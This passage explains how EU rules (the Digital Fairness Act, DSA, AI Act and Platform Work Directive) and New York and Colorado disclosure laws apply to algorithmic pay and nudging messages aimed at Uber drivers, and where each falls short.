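The Digital Fairness Act would regulate what traders do to consumers. An Uber passenger is a consumer, but the driver is selling her work, so the ban on manipulative interfaces would not cover a message urging her to stay online until she reaches $330. Article 13 would apply to the passenger's fare but not to the driver's pay. The DSA probably doesn't protect drivers either, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that Uber's service, at least in the form it examined, was a transport service and not a purely digital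 one.

The AI Act protects everyone, including drivers. It prohibits AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to their social or economic situation, as well as those that manipulate people. This seems to address the fear that dynamic pay offers the neediest drivers the least. But the prohibition applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm, and a series of slightly low offers might never meet those conditions.

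The Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, deals with such systems directly. It covers automated decisions about earnings, including the price of individual jobs. National laws based on it must require platforms to:

- tell workers which main parameters the system uses, how much weight each has, and how a worker's own data or behaviour affects the decisions;
- explain automated decisions on request, and give written reasons for some of them, such as a refusal to pay;
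- have a human take any decision to suspend or close an account;
- review the system's effects at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved;
- avoid processing data about a worker's emotional or psychological state.

These duties also protect self-employed drivers. The directive also forbids using automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers, which is the closest it comes to banning manipulation. This rule protects only people with an employment relationship, so many drivers would have to win employee status before they could use it.

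The first duty could settle whether a driver's record of accepting low offers affects what Uber's app offers her next, which the evidence on Uber's pay leaves open. If it does, the platform would have to disclose this. But a general description such as "your activity on the app" would be far less useful than the tests outsiders would like to run, so much depends on how much detail national authorities demand. The rule on emotional data has a similar weakness, because a system can use a stand-in for that data, such as the hours since a driver logged in.

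The directive doesn't stop a platform from paying two drivers differently for the same trip. It also has no effect in Britain, where Binns and colleagues gathered their data. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, and drivers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has done so.

American states have relied more on disclosure. Since November 2025, New York has required many sellers that personalise prices to tell customers that an algorithm set the price using their personal data. Colorado requires ride-hailing companies to tell drivers what the passenger paid for each trip, whereas Uber gives British drivers only a weekly average of its share. A Colorado driver can therefore see when Uber keeps half the fare, but neither state's disclosure rule limits how much Uber may keep.
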